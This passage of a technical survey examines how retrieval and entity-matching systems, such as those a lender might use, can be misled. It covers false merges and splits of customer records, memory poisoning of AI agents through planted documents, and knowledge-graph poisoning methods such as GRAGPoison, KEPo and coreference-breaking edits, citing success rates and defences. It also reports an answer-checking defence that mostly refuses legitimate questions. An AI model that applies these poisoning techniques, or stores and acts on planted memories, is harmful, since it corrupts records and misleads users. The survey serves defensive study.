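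Vector databases do not perform such checks by default. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) reviewed the documentation of seven widely used systems: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in way to verify that a stored vector was intact, detect unusual vectors as they arrived or prove which text and model had produced a vector. The five dedicated databases offered access controls and encrypted connections, and most had at least partial logs of who used them.

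The review covers only what the products offered in May 2026, and operators may have added their own checks. Wanger, who developed a scheme that signs each vector so that software can detect later changes, also has an interest in the finding. Still, the gap is consistent with the attacks in this section. A database can confirm that an authorised account uploaded a vector without being able to check whether the vector matches the text stored beside it.

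## Entity records that are wrongly split, merged or overwritten

A retrieval system that looks up a borrower by customer number returns whatever the customer table holds under that number. If two companies are listed under one number, or one company is split across two, the system can retrieve the intended record, quote it accurately and still give a wrong answer. An attacker who can cause such an error doesn't need to plant text or tamper with vectors.

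A false split helps someone hide their own history, while a false merge helps them claim someone else's. For example, a man who defaulted on a loan might apply again with his name spelled differently, and a lender that keeps the two records apart will treat him as a new customer. A new company could appear to have ten years of repaid loans if the lender's software merges its record with that of an established firm with a similar name. Someone could also use a false merge to attach debts to a rival. Stricter matching reduces false merges but increases false splits, so a lender can't guard against both just by adjusting the matching threshold.

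### Pairs the software never compares

Entity resolution starts with blocking, which chooses the pairs of records that the matcher will compare. *Probing the Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models* (Akbarian Rastaghi, 2022) describes four ways to choose them. The software can pair records with similar field values, pair records that a hash function maps to the same code, sort the records by a field and pair close neighbours, or use deep learning to find records with similar meanings.

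One wrong value can cause a false split. Suppose a lender blocks on year of birth, and a clerk types 1948 instead of 1984 for a returning customer. The software never compares the customer's two records, even if everything else in them matches. A second round of blocking on postcode would get them compared unless the customer has also moved, but each extra round adds comparisons.

De Meer Pardo, Lehmann and colleagues (2024), in *GraLMatch*, give an idea of how many true matches blocking can lose. They trained a model to match company records from different financial data providers. The model found 96.1% of the true matches in labelled test pairs of artificial companies, but only 79.5% when blocking chose the candidate pairs from 174,000 records. Blocking had left out some of the true pairs, even though it combined two methods, one based on shared securities codes and the other on shared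 words.

These losses were accidental. Someone who wants a false split could cause the same loss on purpose by changing the fields used for blocking.

### Scoring a pair of records

The classic way to score a candidate pair comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. It gives each field a weight based on two rates, which *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019) defines. The agreement rate, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same entity. The chance rate, u, is the probability that it agrees when they describe different entities. The weights are

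- log₂(m / u) if the field agrees
- log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)) if it disagrees

The software adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. If the weights are base-2 logarithms, the total is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds of a match. The rates below are invented.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
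| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.02 | +5.3 | −2.3 |

A pair of records scores about 21.7 bits if all three fields agree and about 11.9 if only the name disagrees. A threshold of 15 therefore links the first pair and rejects the second, even though both records in the second pair could belong to a woman who changed her name when she married.

The threshold has to suit the size of the table. A score of 21.7 bits means that full agreement is 3.42 million times as likely for a true match as for a non-match. Binette and Steorts point out that the method is easier to interpret as a probability that the records match. If a new record has exactly one match among a million stored records, each pair starts with about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Full agreement raises that probability to 77%, while a pair whose names differ reaches only 0.4%. In a table of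 10,000 customers, full agreement would raise it to more than 99%.

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person for clerical review. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that they proved this rule sends as few pairs as possible to review for given rates of false links and missed links. With thresholds of 10 and 15 bits, a clerk would review the pair with the changed name. The clerk would also review anyone who had moved, since a pair with disagreeing postcodes scores 14.1 bits.

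The usual way of estimating the rates assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the records match. This assumption often fails for companies. Two firms in one group may share an address, a telephone number and most of a name, so adding a separate weight for each counts much the same evidence several times. Tarnwick Freight Ltd and Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd could score high this way if they rented offices in the same building.

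The rates also come from ordinary records, so they reflect how often honest people move, marry or mistype, not how someone might choose details to mislead the software. In the example, giving a different name lowers the score by 9.8 bits, whatever the reason for the difference. Leaving a field blank can also help an impostor. If the software gives missing values a weight of zero, a person with the same name and birth date as an established customer scores 14.1 bits with the wrong postcode but 16.4, enough for a link, with no postcode. A lender could prevent this by refusing to link records automatically when a required field is blank.

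### Matchers built on language models

Newer matchers turn each record into text and use a language model to judge whether two records match. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs in 1,215 training runs on nine datasets of products, software, publications, books and films. A bi-encoder embeds each record separately, while a cross-encoder scores the two records together, as in reranking. A generative matcher also takes both records but writes its answer as text, such as "yes" or "no".

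Cross-encoders were consistently more accurate than bi-encoders, but bi-encoders suit blocking better because their vectors can be reused. Generative matchers did about as well as cross-encoders on familiar data and better when the record layout or the dataset changed. Larger models were not reliably better because they relied more on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A lender that trains a matcher on last year's customers could therefore get worse matches for new customers by choosing a larger model.

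In a thesis, Akbarian Rastaghi designed five tests of this kind of fragility, all of which imitate what happens when an organisation adds a new data source. The tests change the order of the columns, remove less important columns, delete values, add irrelevant columns, or mix up the types of data. Akbarian Rastaghi found that matchers built on language models tend to learn spurious patterns. A matcher called RobEM was significantly more robust than earlier ones after fairly simple modifications, such as leaving out column names and correcting for the shortage of true matches in the training data. Moslemi and colleagues also report that matchers with high benchmark scores become much less accurate on data with a different structure or vocabulary.

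The order of the two records can matter too. A cross-encoder or generative matcher receives one record before the other, so it may match A to B but not B to A. Olar (2025), in *On the Asymmetrical Nature of Entity Matching Using Pre-Trained Transformers*, found that this asymmetry materially affects the final groups of records. In a lender's system, the order in which two files load could determine whether the software treats two borrowers as one. A bi-encoder that uses cosine similarity avoids the problem because its score is the same in both directions. With the other designs, a lender could run each pair in both orders and review the disagreements, using twice the computation.

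### How one false link joins two companies

Matching produces a list of linked pairs, which clustering turns into groups. The simplest rule is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, it treats all three as the same entity.

Suppose one company has three records and another has four, and the matcher has correctly linked every pair within each company, three for the first and six for the second. If it then wrongly links one record from the first company to one from the second, the rule that groups all connected records merges the seven into one group with 21 pairs. Twelve of those pairs (3 × 4) are false, so one error in ten links makes 57% of the pairs wrong.

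De Meer Pardo and colleagues measured this effect on company records. The table shows precision (the share of linked pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of true pairs that the system linked).

| Records | Measure | Matched pairs only | After transitive grouping | After removing suspicious links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled real companies | Precision | 94.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| Labelled real companies | Recall | 99.3% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
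| Artificial companies | Precision | 77.0% | below 0.01% | 98.8% |
| Artificial companies | Recall | 79.5% | 82.3% | 43.3% |

The artificial dataset was much larger, and many of its company names shared words such as "energy" or "networks". False links chained unrelated companies into very large groups. A group of 10,000 records contains about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them false, so precision fell almost to zero. The artificial data may better represent a full-scale system, because the labelled real records were few and mostly easy to match by their identifiers.

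Their method for removing links, GraLMatch, relies on the shape of the groups. A false link is often the only connection between two dense clusters. In very large groups, GraLMatch removes the smallest set of links that would split the group. In smaller ones, it removes the link with the highest betweenness, which is

c(e) = Σ σ(s, t | e) / σ(s, t), summed over all pairs of records s and t

σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between records s and t, and σ(s, t | e) is the number of those paths that use link e. In the seven-record example, the false link scores 12 because every path between the two companies uses it, while no other link scores above 5. GraLMatch continues until no group has more records than there are data providers, on the assumption that each provider has at most one record per company.

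On the artificial companies, this pruning nearly eliminated false merges but cut recall by almost half. One likely reason is that some true groups also depend on a single link. After a takeover, only one provider may have recorded that the buyer and the acquired company now belong together, and the link through its record looks just like a mistake. A matcher that makes fewer false links needs less pruning. A version trained on far fewer, easier examples was more precise on matched pairs (83.1%) and kept more of the true pairs at the end (57.9%).

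GraLMatch should also work less well against an attacker who prepares for it by planting several consistent false records. These would create several links between two companies, so no single link would stand out.

### Why large groups attract more false matches

Some systems process records one at a time and ask a language model whether each new record belongs to an existing group. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that the model becomes more likely to answer yes as the group grows. They used records of French government suppliers and relied on company registration numbers to determine which records belonged together. For each of 266 companies, they showed a model between one and sixteen of the company's records, without the registration number, and asked whether another record belonged to the same company. Some of these test records did, and others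 came from a different company with a similar name.

| Model | False matches accepted, one record shown | False matches accepted, sixteen shown | True matches accepted, one record shown | True matches accepted, sixteen shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

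The extra records made the models only slightly better at telling companies apart. In the six open models that Han and colleagues tested, the probability that a model scores a random true match above a random false one rose by 0.05 to 0.08. Most of the change came from the models accepting weaker evidence for a match. Each added record brings another city, legal form or word that a similar company might share. Prompt length was not the cause, because showing one record sixteen times reduced false matches in five of the six models.

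One false merge also made the next more likely. The researchers replaced one of a company's four correct records with a record from another company, then offered the model a second record from that other company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% when all four records were correct. Acceptance rose in all six open models. An attacker who gets one false record into an established company's file may therefore find it easier to add more, although the experiment tested existing companies with similar names, not deliberate deception.

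With better data, from Czech and Bulgarian records where a full address usually identified the company, larger groups no longer increased false matches. But replacing one of the four correct records with one from another company still raised Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of that other company's second record from 2.4% to 67.5%.

Han and colleagues recommend using labelled examples to choose a cutoff that gives the required precision. For five of the six open models, this method found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true pairs as comparing new records only with the first record in each group, with no detectable loss of precision. Rechecking a group's members later did not help, so it is better to stop a false record before it enters the group.

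### Which values survive

After grouping the records, the software must choose which name, address and identifiers to keep in the golden record. A rule that keeps the newest value lets anyone who can submit an update overwrite a correct value. A rule that keeps the most common value can fail if someone submits the same false address through several channels. If the software has already wrongly merged Tarnwick Freight Ltd with Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd, any rule could produce a record with one company's registration number and the other's address. The payments ledger might then attach both companies' debts to that record.

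Ordinary business events can also overwrite identifiers. De Meer Pardo and colleagues explain that, after a takeover, a data provider may replace the acquired company's Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies, with the buyer's. Software that matches on this code alone will then merge the two companies. Providers make such changes at different times, so two databases can also list different codes for the acquired company, causing a false split. The researchers counted a buyer and the company it absorbed as one entity, but a lender may need to keep them apart to know which company signed a loan.

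Some newer systems keep the old value when a record is updated. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Zep, which uses a language model to compare each new fact with related stored facts. If two conflict, Zep marks the older one as valid only until the new one took effect. An investigator can then find the old value and undo a bad change more easily. But the new value still becomes the current one, so the system uses a false update until somebody notices it.

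### Little research on deliberate deception

Very few studies test whether someone can deliberately deceive an entity matcher. In *First Steps towards Data-Driven Adversarial Deduplication*, Paredes, Simari and colleagues (2018) observed that research on entity resolution usually assumes duplicates come from innocent causes such as typing errors. They studied people on hacker forums who use several accounts to hide their identity, and trained software to recognise accounts with similar writing. Their results were preliminary, partly because it is hard to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

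Aid organisations face a similar problem when somebody registers twice. *xDup* (2026), a system that lets them compare their lists privately, matches people on biographical details they supply. The paper assumes that the organisations can check these details, and warns that the method is inappropriate if people can lie undetected. It also describes how someone could abuse the matcher without corrupting any record, by trying to register with another person's details to learn whether that person already receives aid.

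*PiMRef* (2025) reports a rare test with deliberately altered names, using a detector of phishing emails. The detector has to recognise which brand an email claims to come from, even if the sender has misspelled it. A missed match is like a false split, because the software fails to connect the name in the email to the known company. The researchers used automated tools to alter names and wording, and the part of the detector that picks out names was generally robust to inserted words, typing errors and paraphrasing. However, a borrower who wants to hide a history can choose an entirely different name, whereas a misspelled brand in a phishing email still has to look familiar to the victim.

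None of these three studies measured how often a person could force a false split or merge in a bank's customer table. The success rates of text poisoning attacks can't be used as an estimate, because those attacks target different software.

### What AI agents remember about people and companies

AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, often save notes for later conversations. These notes can act as entity records, such as a note that a client wants invoices sent to a certain address or that Tarnwick Freight Ltd always pays on time. Many agents write them directly from conversations and documents, without the match scores or clerical review that a customer database might use. An agent also automatically files a note about "the user" under the account holder, so an attacker can put a false fact in the right person's record without fooling a record-matching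 system.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document could plant a false memory about the person who opened it. The attacker controlled the document but had no access to the memory store or to later conversations. They tried 500 false memories about preferences and beliefs and 200 about how the agent should carry out tasks, and counted a memory as stored only if it kept the attacker's meaning. The table also shows how often the model acted on a false memory after the system retrieved it in a later conversation on a related subject.

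| Model | Stored, preferences | Stored, tasks | Acted on, preferences | Acted on, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted storing false memories about tasks much better than the other models did, but it still acted on most of those it retrieved. How well a model resists storing false memories is therefore a poor predictor of what it does with one already stored.

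In related conversations, the system retrieved the planted memory at least 90% of the time. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations for preferences and 3% to 66% for tasks. In unrelated conversations, it succeeded at most 1% of the time for preferences and 5% for tasks. An attacker can also reword a memory to bring its embedding closer to those of likely questions, much as in a concept attack on a document store. A false note about a borrower could therefore go unnoticed for months and appear when an analyst asks about that borrower.

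Instructions telling the model not to save memories from outside documents protected some models better than others. The best automatically refined instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. The same attack never succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the study, so the exact rates may be out of date.

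Planted memories can also spread. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence, in which the system retrieves the original false entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves later entries that repeat the false content. For example, an agent that follows a false instruction about invoices may save a summary of what it did, and deleting the original entry would leave that summary in place. Propagation resembles the false merges in the French supplier data, where one wrong record made the next more likely.

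Yang and colleagues added one malicious passage to a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They ran 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks on five memory systems. Some sequences began with dozens of harmless conversations to fill the memory. All five systems were vulnerable, to very different degrees. Tailoring the passage to the memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison.

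Even basic duplicate checks can stop some attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent it. But duplicate checks can't stop an attack that needs to store a false memory only once.

Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence what an assistant remembered. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the assistant with a prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. All the senders were real businesses promoting themselves, and one prompt promoted a web address easy to confuse with a well-known site. Microsoft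 counted attempts, not successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

*FIRME* (2026), a memory system that records investors' interests, checks each name against a registry of canonical identifiers. It first looks for matches by fixed rules, then asks a language model to score the remaining candidates from 0 to 1. Ordinary software applies the cutoff and assigns the identifier, so the model can't invent one. But the scoring instructions don't clearly separate related concepts from identical ones. They define 0.8 or more as probably the same thing, yet use that score for "Tax-Free product" and "Tax-Exempt product", their example of closely related concepts. FIRME also saves names from earlier matches as aliases and reuses them, so a wrong match could keep sending facts to the wrong record until somebody removes the alias.

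## Knowledge graphs built from altered text

A knowledge graph stores entities as nodes and their relations as edges, so a system can answer a question by following edges instead of looking for a similar passage. For example, a lender could trace a borrower through several companies to its ultimate owner, even if no single document gives the whole chain. Graph-based RAG uses a language model to build such a graph from ordinary documents. One false or ambiguous sentence can then become a node or edge that many later answers rely on.

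### From text to graph, and from question to node

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's GraphRAG builds a knowledge graph from text. The program splits the text into chunks, and a language model extracts the entities and relations from each one. The program then merges the resulting small graphs, so that mentions of one entity in different chunks should become a single node. It groups closely connected nodes into communities, and a language model summarizes each community.

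Every node and edge also has a short plain-language description. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the program uses these descriptions in local search, which answers questions about particular entities. The program embeds the question and selects the entities whose descriptions are closest to it. It then collects the relations attached to those entities, giving priority to relations between two selected entities and to entities with many connections. The language model receives the entities and relations along with related text chunks and community summaries. Global search, which handles broad questions about the whole collection, relies on the community summaries instead.

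Selecting the starting nodes is a form of entity linking. If a question about Tarnwick Freight Ltd leads to the node for Tarnwick Freight Services Ltd, the system will collect the wrong company's owners, debts and addresses.

### Why some planted text gets lost

Liang and colleagues tried the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG* on ordinary RAG, GraphRAG and LightRAG, a lighter open-source program that searches a graph and text chunks together. They used four sets of about 300 questions, each requiring several steps of reasoning, and planted five short texts per question. The table gives the share of questions the systems answered wrongly.

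| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Graphs weaken the attack in several ways. Each *PoisonedRAG* passage includes a copy of the target question, which contains no fact to turn into an edge. The language model may also leave out the false claim during extraction, particularly when the same prompt contains genuine text that contradicts it. If the claim enters the graph, it often introduces an entity with few connections, which ranks below well-connected ones.

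This protection is partial, since the graph systems still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly. Some of those errors may have been ordinary mistakes, because the test counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

### One false relation, several wrong answers

Liang and colleagues then designed GRAGPoison, an attack on knowledge graphs. Their example uses two questions about the malware Stuxnet, how to detect it and how to stop it. Both answers depend on which technique the malware uses, so one false relation about the technique can make both answers wrong. The attack also plants text that links the false technique to other entities, giving it enough connections to compete with the true one.

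The attacker can add documents but cannot access the graph, so they use a language model to guess from the target questions which relations those questions share. With GPT-4o writing the planted text, GraphRAG answered 76% to 96% of the questions wrongly. Each planted relation affected an average of 2.3 to 3.4 questions. For a lender, a false statement that one company owns another could affect answers about debts, ownership and exposure to sanctions.

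A wrong edge can therefore do more damage than a passage written for one question, but it mainly affects answers that depend on that edge. When Liang and colleagues sampled questions the attack had not targeted, the answers stayed the same. An organisation that monitors a graph with random test questions could easily miss the attack.

The attack remained effective against all three defences tested: relying on the model's own knowledge, paraphrasing the question, and checking whether the model's reasoning was consistent.

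### False facts presented as later developments

A planted claim is less convincing if it openly contradicts the rest of the graph. The attack in *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this contradiction by presenting the false fact as a recent change. For example, if the documents correctly place a bakery on Mill Street, an attacker could plant text saying that it moved from there to Castle Street last month after a flood. The true fact stays in the graph and makes the false one more believable, because businesses sometimes move.

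Chen and colleagues explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text Y of n tokens is, given existing text X:

perplexity(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

Suppose a false claim of 10 tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ given the true facts, and so a perplexity of 100. If a 10-token history with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ comes first and makes the claim almost certain, the 20 tokens together have a perplexity of only 5.6. Some of this drop comes from averaging over more tokens, and a model may not find the claim almost certain in practice, but this example shows how a filter that looks for unexpected text could miss the attack.

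The attacker can plant text in sources the system collects and can ask it questions, but has no access to its documents, graph or models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the planted text and to judge whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. They tested the attack on questions about stories, on questions about medicine, and on MuSiQue. The table gives average success rates, including for HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system.

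| System | *PoisonedRAG* | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

Local search was more vulnerable than global search because it compares the question with individual nodes and edges, while global search draws on whole communities, of which a planted text makes up only a small part. Questions about a single company are therefore at greater risk, since local search is best suited to them.

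Without the invented history, the success rate on the story questions in LightRAG's local search fell from 63.3% to 36.6%. Changing the language model that wrote the final answer made little difference.

Chen and colleagues tested three defences on GraphRAG's global search: paraphrasing the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious passages. On the story questions, these lowered the attack's success rate from 41.6% to between 41.0% and 41.5%. The small effect is unsurprising because two of the defences target commands or odd wording, and KEPo's text reads like ordinary news. Checking the claimed change against an official register would be more relevant, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

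### A filter that misses the graph

These studies tested attacks on different data, so they don't show whether text or graphs are easier to poison. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared both kinds of attack on one LightRAG system that answered questions about UK building rules. With five planted passages per question, an attack like *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, and an attack adapted from GRAGPoison succeeded on 22. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value and omitted the correct one.

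The graph attack may have done worse partly because the original relied on claiming that the false value was more recent, and the adapted version did not make that claim. Both rates are much lower than those of Liang and colleagues, probably because the scoring was stricter and the planted text usually appeared beside the correct rule instead of replacing it. When only one passage was planted, every answer to a targeted question cited it, but the text attack succeeded only 11% to 16% of the time.

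One defence removed text chunks whose source file was not on an approved list. It met the study's target for reducing attacks, with no measurable loss of accuracy on a clean store. But in a later test, when the approved list left out a genuine amendment to the rules, the amendment's wording still reached the language model in 14 of 16 measurable cases. It came through the descriptions of nodes and edges, which did not record their source document. An administrator who removes a false document from the text store may therefore leave its claims in the graph.

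Another defence checked every sentence of an answer against the evidence it cited. It also stopped the attacks, but mostly by refusing to answer. Configurations with this check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 points of accuracy on a clean store.

### Editing text that is already there

Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who changes a few words in existing documents, such as Wikipedia pages, without adding new ones. They tested two attacks on GraphRAG, using GPT-4o-mini to build the graph and GPT-4o to rewrite the text.

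The targeted attack, TKPA, aims at chosen questions. It finds the entity a question is about, then looks for a community where that entity is well connected and the summary is short, so that a small edit changes much of the summary. A language model rewrites the most influential passages about the entity and its direct neighbours, changing facts or tone but keeping the style. When GraphRAG next builds the graph, the changes enter the nodes, edges and summaries. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one edited passage and 91.2% with three.

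The highest success rate, 93.1%, was for questions about *The Little Prince*. The paper's main claim cites this rate alongside 48 changed words out of 94,496, but 48 was the smallest edit and the average was 155. The total also looks wrong, because English editions of the book have roughly 17,000 words. If 94,496 is a character count, as seems likely, 48 words would be about 0.3% of the book instead of 0.05%, which is still a small edit. For Wikipedia pages about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble, the success rates were 89.5% and 91.2%, with an average of about 330 changed words.

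Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the finished graph, yet the attacker needs the graph's structure to choose the edits. An attacker could build a similar graph only if they knew which documents the system contains. Chen and colleagues left the two attacks out of their comparison because both attacks require full access to the database. The attacks are therefore more plausible against a system built from a few public pages than against one built from a bank's private files.

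### Breaking the references that tell the system who is meant

The general attack, UKPA, is meant to spoil as many answers as possible when the attacker doesn't know the questions. It targets coreference, the use of words such as "she", "it" or "the company" to refer to something named elsewhere. A program that builds a graph has to work out these references to attach each fact to the right node.

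Here is an invented example:

- **Original:** Marla Finch opened a bakery in Ludlow. She also trained Tom Reed.
- **Edited:** Marla Finch opened a bakery in Ludlow. The baker also trained Tom Reed.

A language model can extract from the original that Marla Finch opened a bakery and that she trained Tom Reed. Given the edited version, it may create a second node called "the baker" and attach Tom Reed to that. A search for whom Marla Finch trained would then start at her node and find no link to him. This is more likely if the two sentences fall into different chunks.

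Most people would still understand the edited sentences, and neither is false, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. But the graph wrongly splits one entity into separate nodes. In a lender's files, the same kind of edit could attach a borrower's missed payment to a node called "the haulier", where a search for the borrower would not find it.

To choose its edits, UKPA uses a language model to list the references in each chunk and suggest small changes that weaken them. It then estimates how much each change would alter the entities and relations extracted from that chunk. This requires access to the text but not the graph.

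Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, which they counted at 134,072 words, and 32 words in *The Little Prince*. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without targeting references, lowered accuracy only to 85% in both systems. The choice of words therefore seems to matter more than the number of edits.

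The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 20 to 30 questions per document. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of 20 questions, with 19 correct answers before the attack and 10 after it. The true accuracy after the attack could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The graphs changed much more than the text did. For the page on the war, only 56% of the original nodes and 28% of the original edges remained in GraphRAG, and 43% and 14% in LightRAG. The total number of nodes in GraphRAG fell from 347 to 327. It should have risen if the attack had only split entities, so the edits probably also led the model to name or select entities differently. Some of the change may have occurred without the edits, since a language model can extract different graphs from the same text.

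A perplexity filter and a language model trained by example to spot altered text each found at most 12% of the passages altered in the two attacks. Against UKPA, the researchers also tried measuring the similarity between the original and edited passages, which found 6% of the edited ones. That method requires a copy of the original, and a defender who has one could compare the two versions word by word and find every edit. The comparison would not help if the attacker had edited a public page before the organisation first copied it.

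### Adding false facts directly to a graph

Some systems use an existing knowledge graph that the public can edit, such as Wikidata. An attacker can add false facts to it without getting them past a language model first. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested this in *RAG Safety* (2025) by inserting triples, facts made of two entities and the relation between them. In their example, a user asks which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. One false triple linking Manchester to England can make the system answer "United Kingdom", as if the Massachusetts town were the English city.

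The attacker in their tests could read the graph and add to it, but could not delete anything and did not know the correct answers. GPT-4 generated five plausible wrong answers to each question, and the attack added up to four triples for each wrong answer. The part of the graph around each question held about 4,200 genuine triples on average, compared with at most 20 added ones. The added triples used only entities and relations already in the graph, so a check for unfamiliar names would not detect them.

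The table shows the results for four systems on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions about facts in the Freebase knowledge graph.

| System | Top answer correct, before | Top answer correct, after | Top answer was one the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 79.6% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| GCR | 78.5% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.7% | 66.2% | 18.9% |
| G-Retriever | 64.5% | 59.6% | 15.0% |

On CWQ, a set of harder questions, RoG's score fell from 56.9% to 40.0%, and the scores of the two other systems tested fell by 6 to 8 points. Adding random false triples had little effect on WebQSP, so the damage came from building a believable path to a wrong answer.

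RoG may have done worst partly because the attack used RoG's own language model to predict which relations the system would follow. GCR held up better, possibly because it uses one model to suggest answers and a separate, general model to choose among them. But a stronger general model is not enough by itself, since the share of questions with a correct top answer still fell from 61.4% to 32.5% when GPT-4 wrote RoG's final answers.

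Zhao and colleagues examined two systems step by step, RoG and SubgraphRAG, and found that planted triples usually reached the language model. The model did not always use them. When SubgraphRAG retrieved a planted answer on CWQ, it repeated that answer only about half the time. The study tested no defences.

### Rewording the question

An attacker who cannot change the graph may still be able to change the question, for example by tampering with software that rewrites it before the search. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) traced the effects of such changes through GNN-RAG. This system links the question to an entity, retrieves the part of the graph around that entity, ranks possible answers with a neural network, and passes them to a language model.

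Two attacks used Llama 3.3 to reword questions from CWQ and WebQSP without changing the correct answers. One replaced the word for a relation with a synonym, such as "portrayed" for "played". The other restructured the question, for instance by asking about its steps in a different order. The attacker needed no access to the graph or the models.

| Question | Accuracy on CWQ | Accuracy on WebQSP |
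|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9% | 74.3% |
| Relation replaced with a synonym | 20.3% | 50.9% |
| Restructured | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The problem was in retrieval, not entity linking, since the system found a correct starting entity about as often as before. For 74% of the restructured CWQ questions, the retrieved part of the graph contained the right answer but usually lacked a usable path to it. When Kumar and Mishra gave the system the reworded question with the original part of the graph, accuracy returned to 52.8%.

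GNN-RAG selects this part of the graph with personalised PageRank, which simulates a random walk along the graph's edges that regularly returns to the starting entity. It keeps the entities visited most often, so it can keep an answer but drop an entity on the path to it.

GNN-RAG's near-total loss of accuracy probably overstates the danger to other systems. Even changing a question from active to passive voice reduced its accuracy on CWQ to 0.5%. Kumar and Mishra also attribute the drop from synonyms to a difference between retrieving from known correct entities and from those identified by the linker. That difference could lower accuracy without any rewording. EPR-KGQA, a system that retrieves by matching patterns of relations, still answered 59.2% of the restructured CWQ questions correctly. On a separate film database, where GNN-RAG retrieved facts differently, restructuring lowered its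 score by only 6.9 points.

As a remedy, Kumar and Mishra predicted which relations would lead to the answer and gave those relations to a language model that chose among GNN-RAG's candidate answers. This raised the model's accuracy on restructured CWQ questions from 45.6% to 51.4%.

Other changes did disrupt entity linking. On the film database, adding a plausible but irrelevant name to the question lowered an automatic linker's success by up to 22.7 points. The same change lowered final accuracy by only 0.9 points when the system already had the correct starting entity.

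Kumar and Mishra also replaced the entity in each question with another of the same kind. This changes the correct answer, so it tests the linker and is not an attack. The linker's success fell from 57.4% to 23.1% on CWQ and from 68.3% to 14.1% on WebQSP, and final accuracy fell almost to zero. When they supplied the new entity's identifier and retrieved the graph around it, accuracy on WebQSP rose from 0.06% to 44.6%.

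## Misidentified customers, assets and risks in practice

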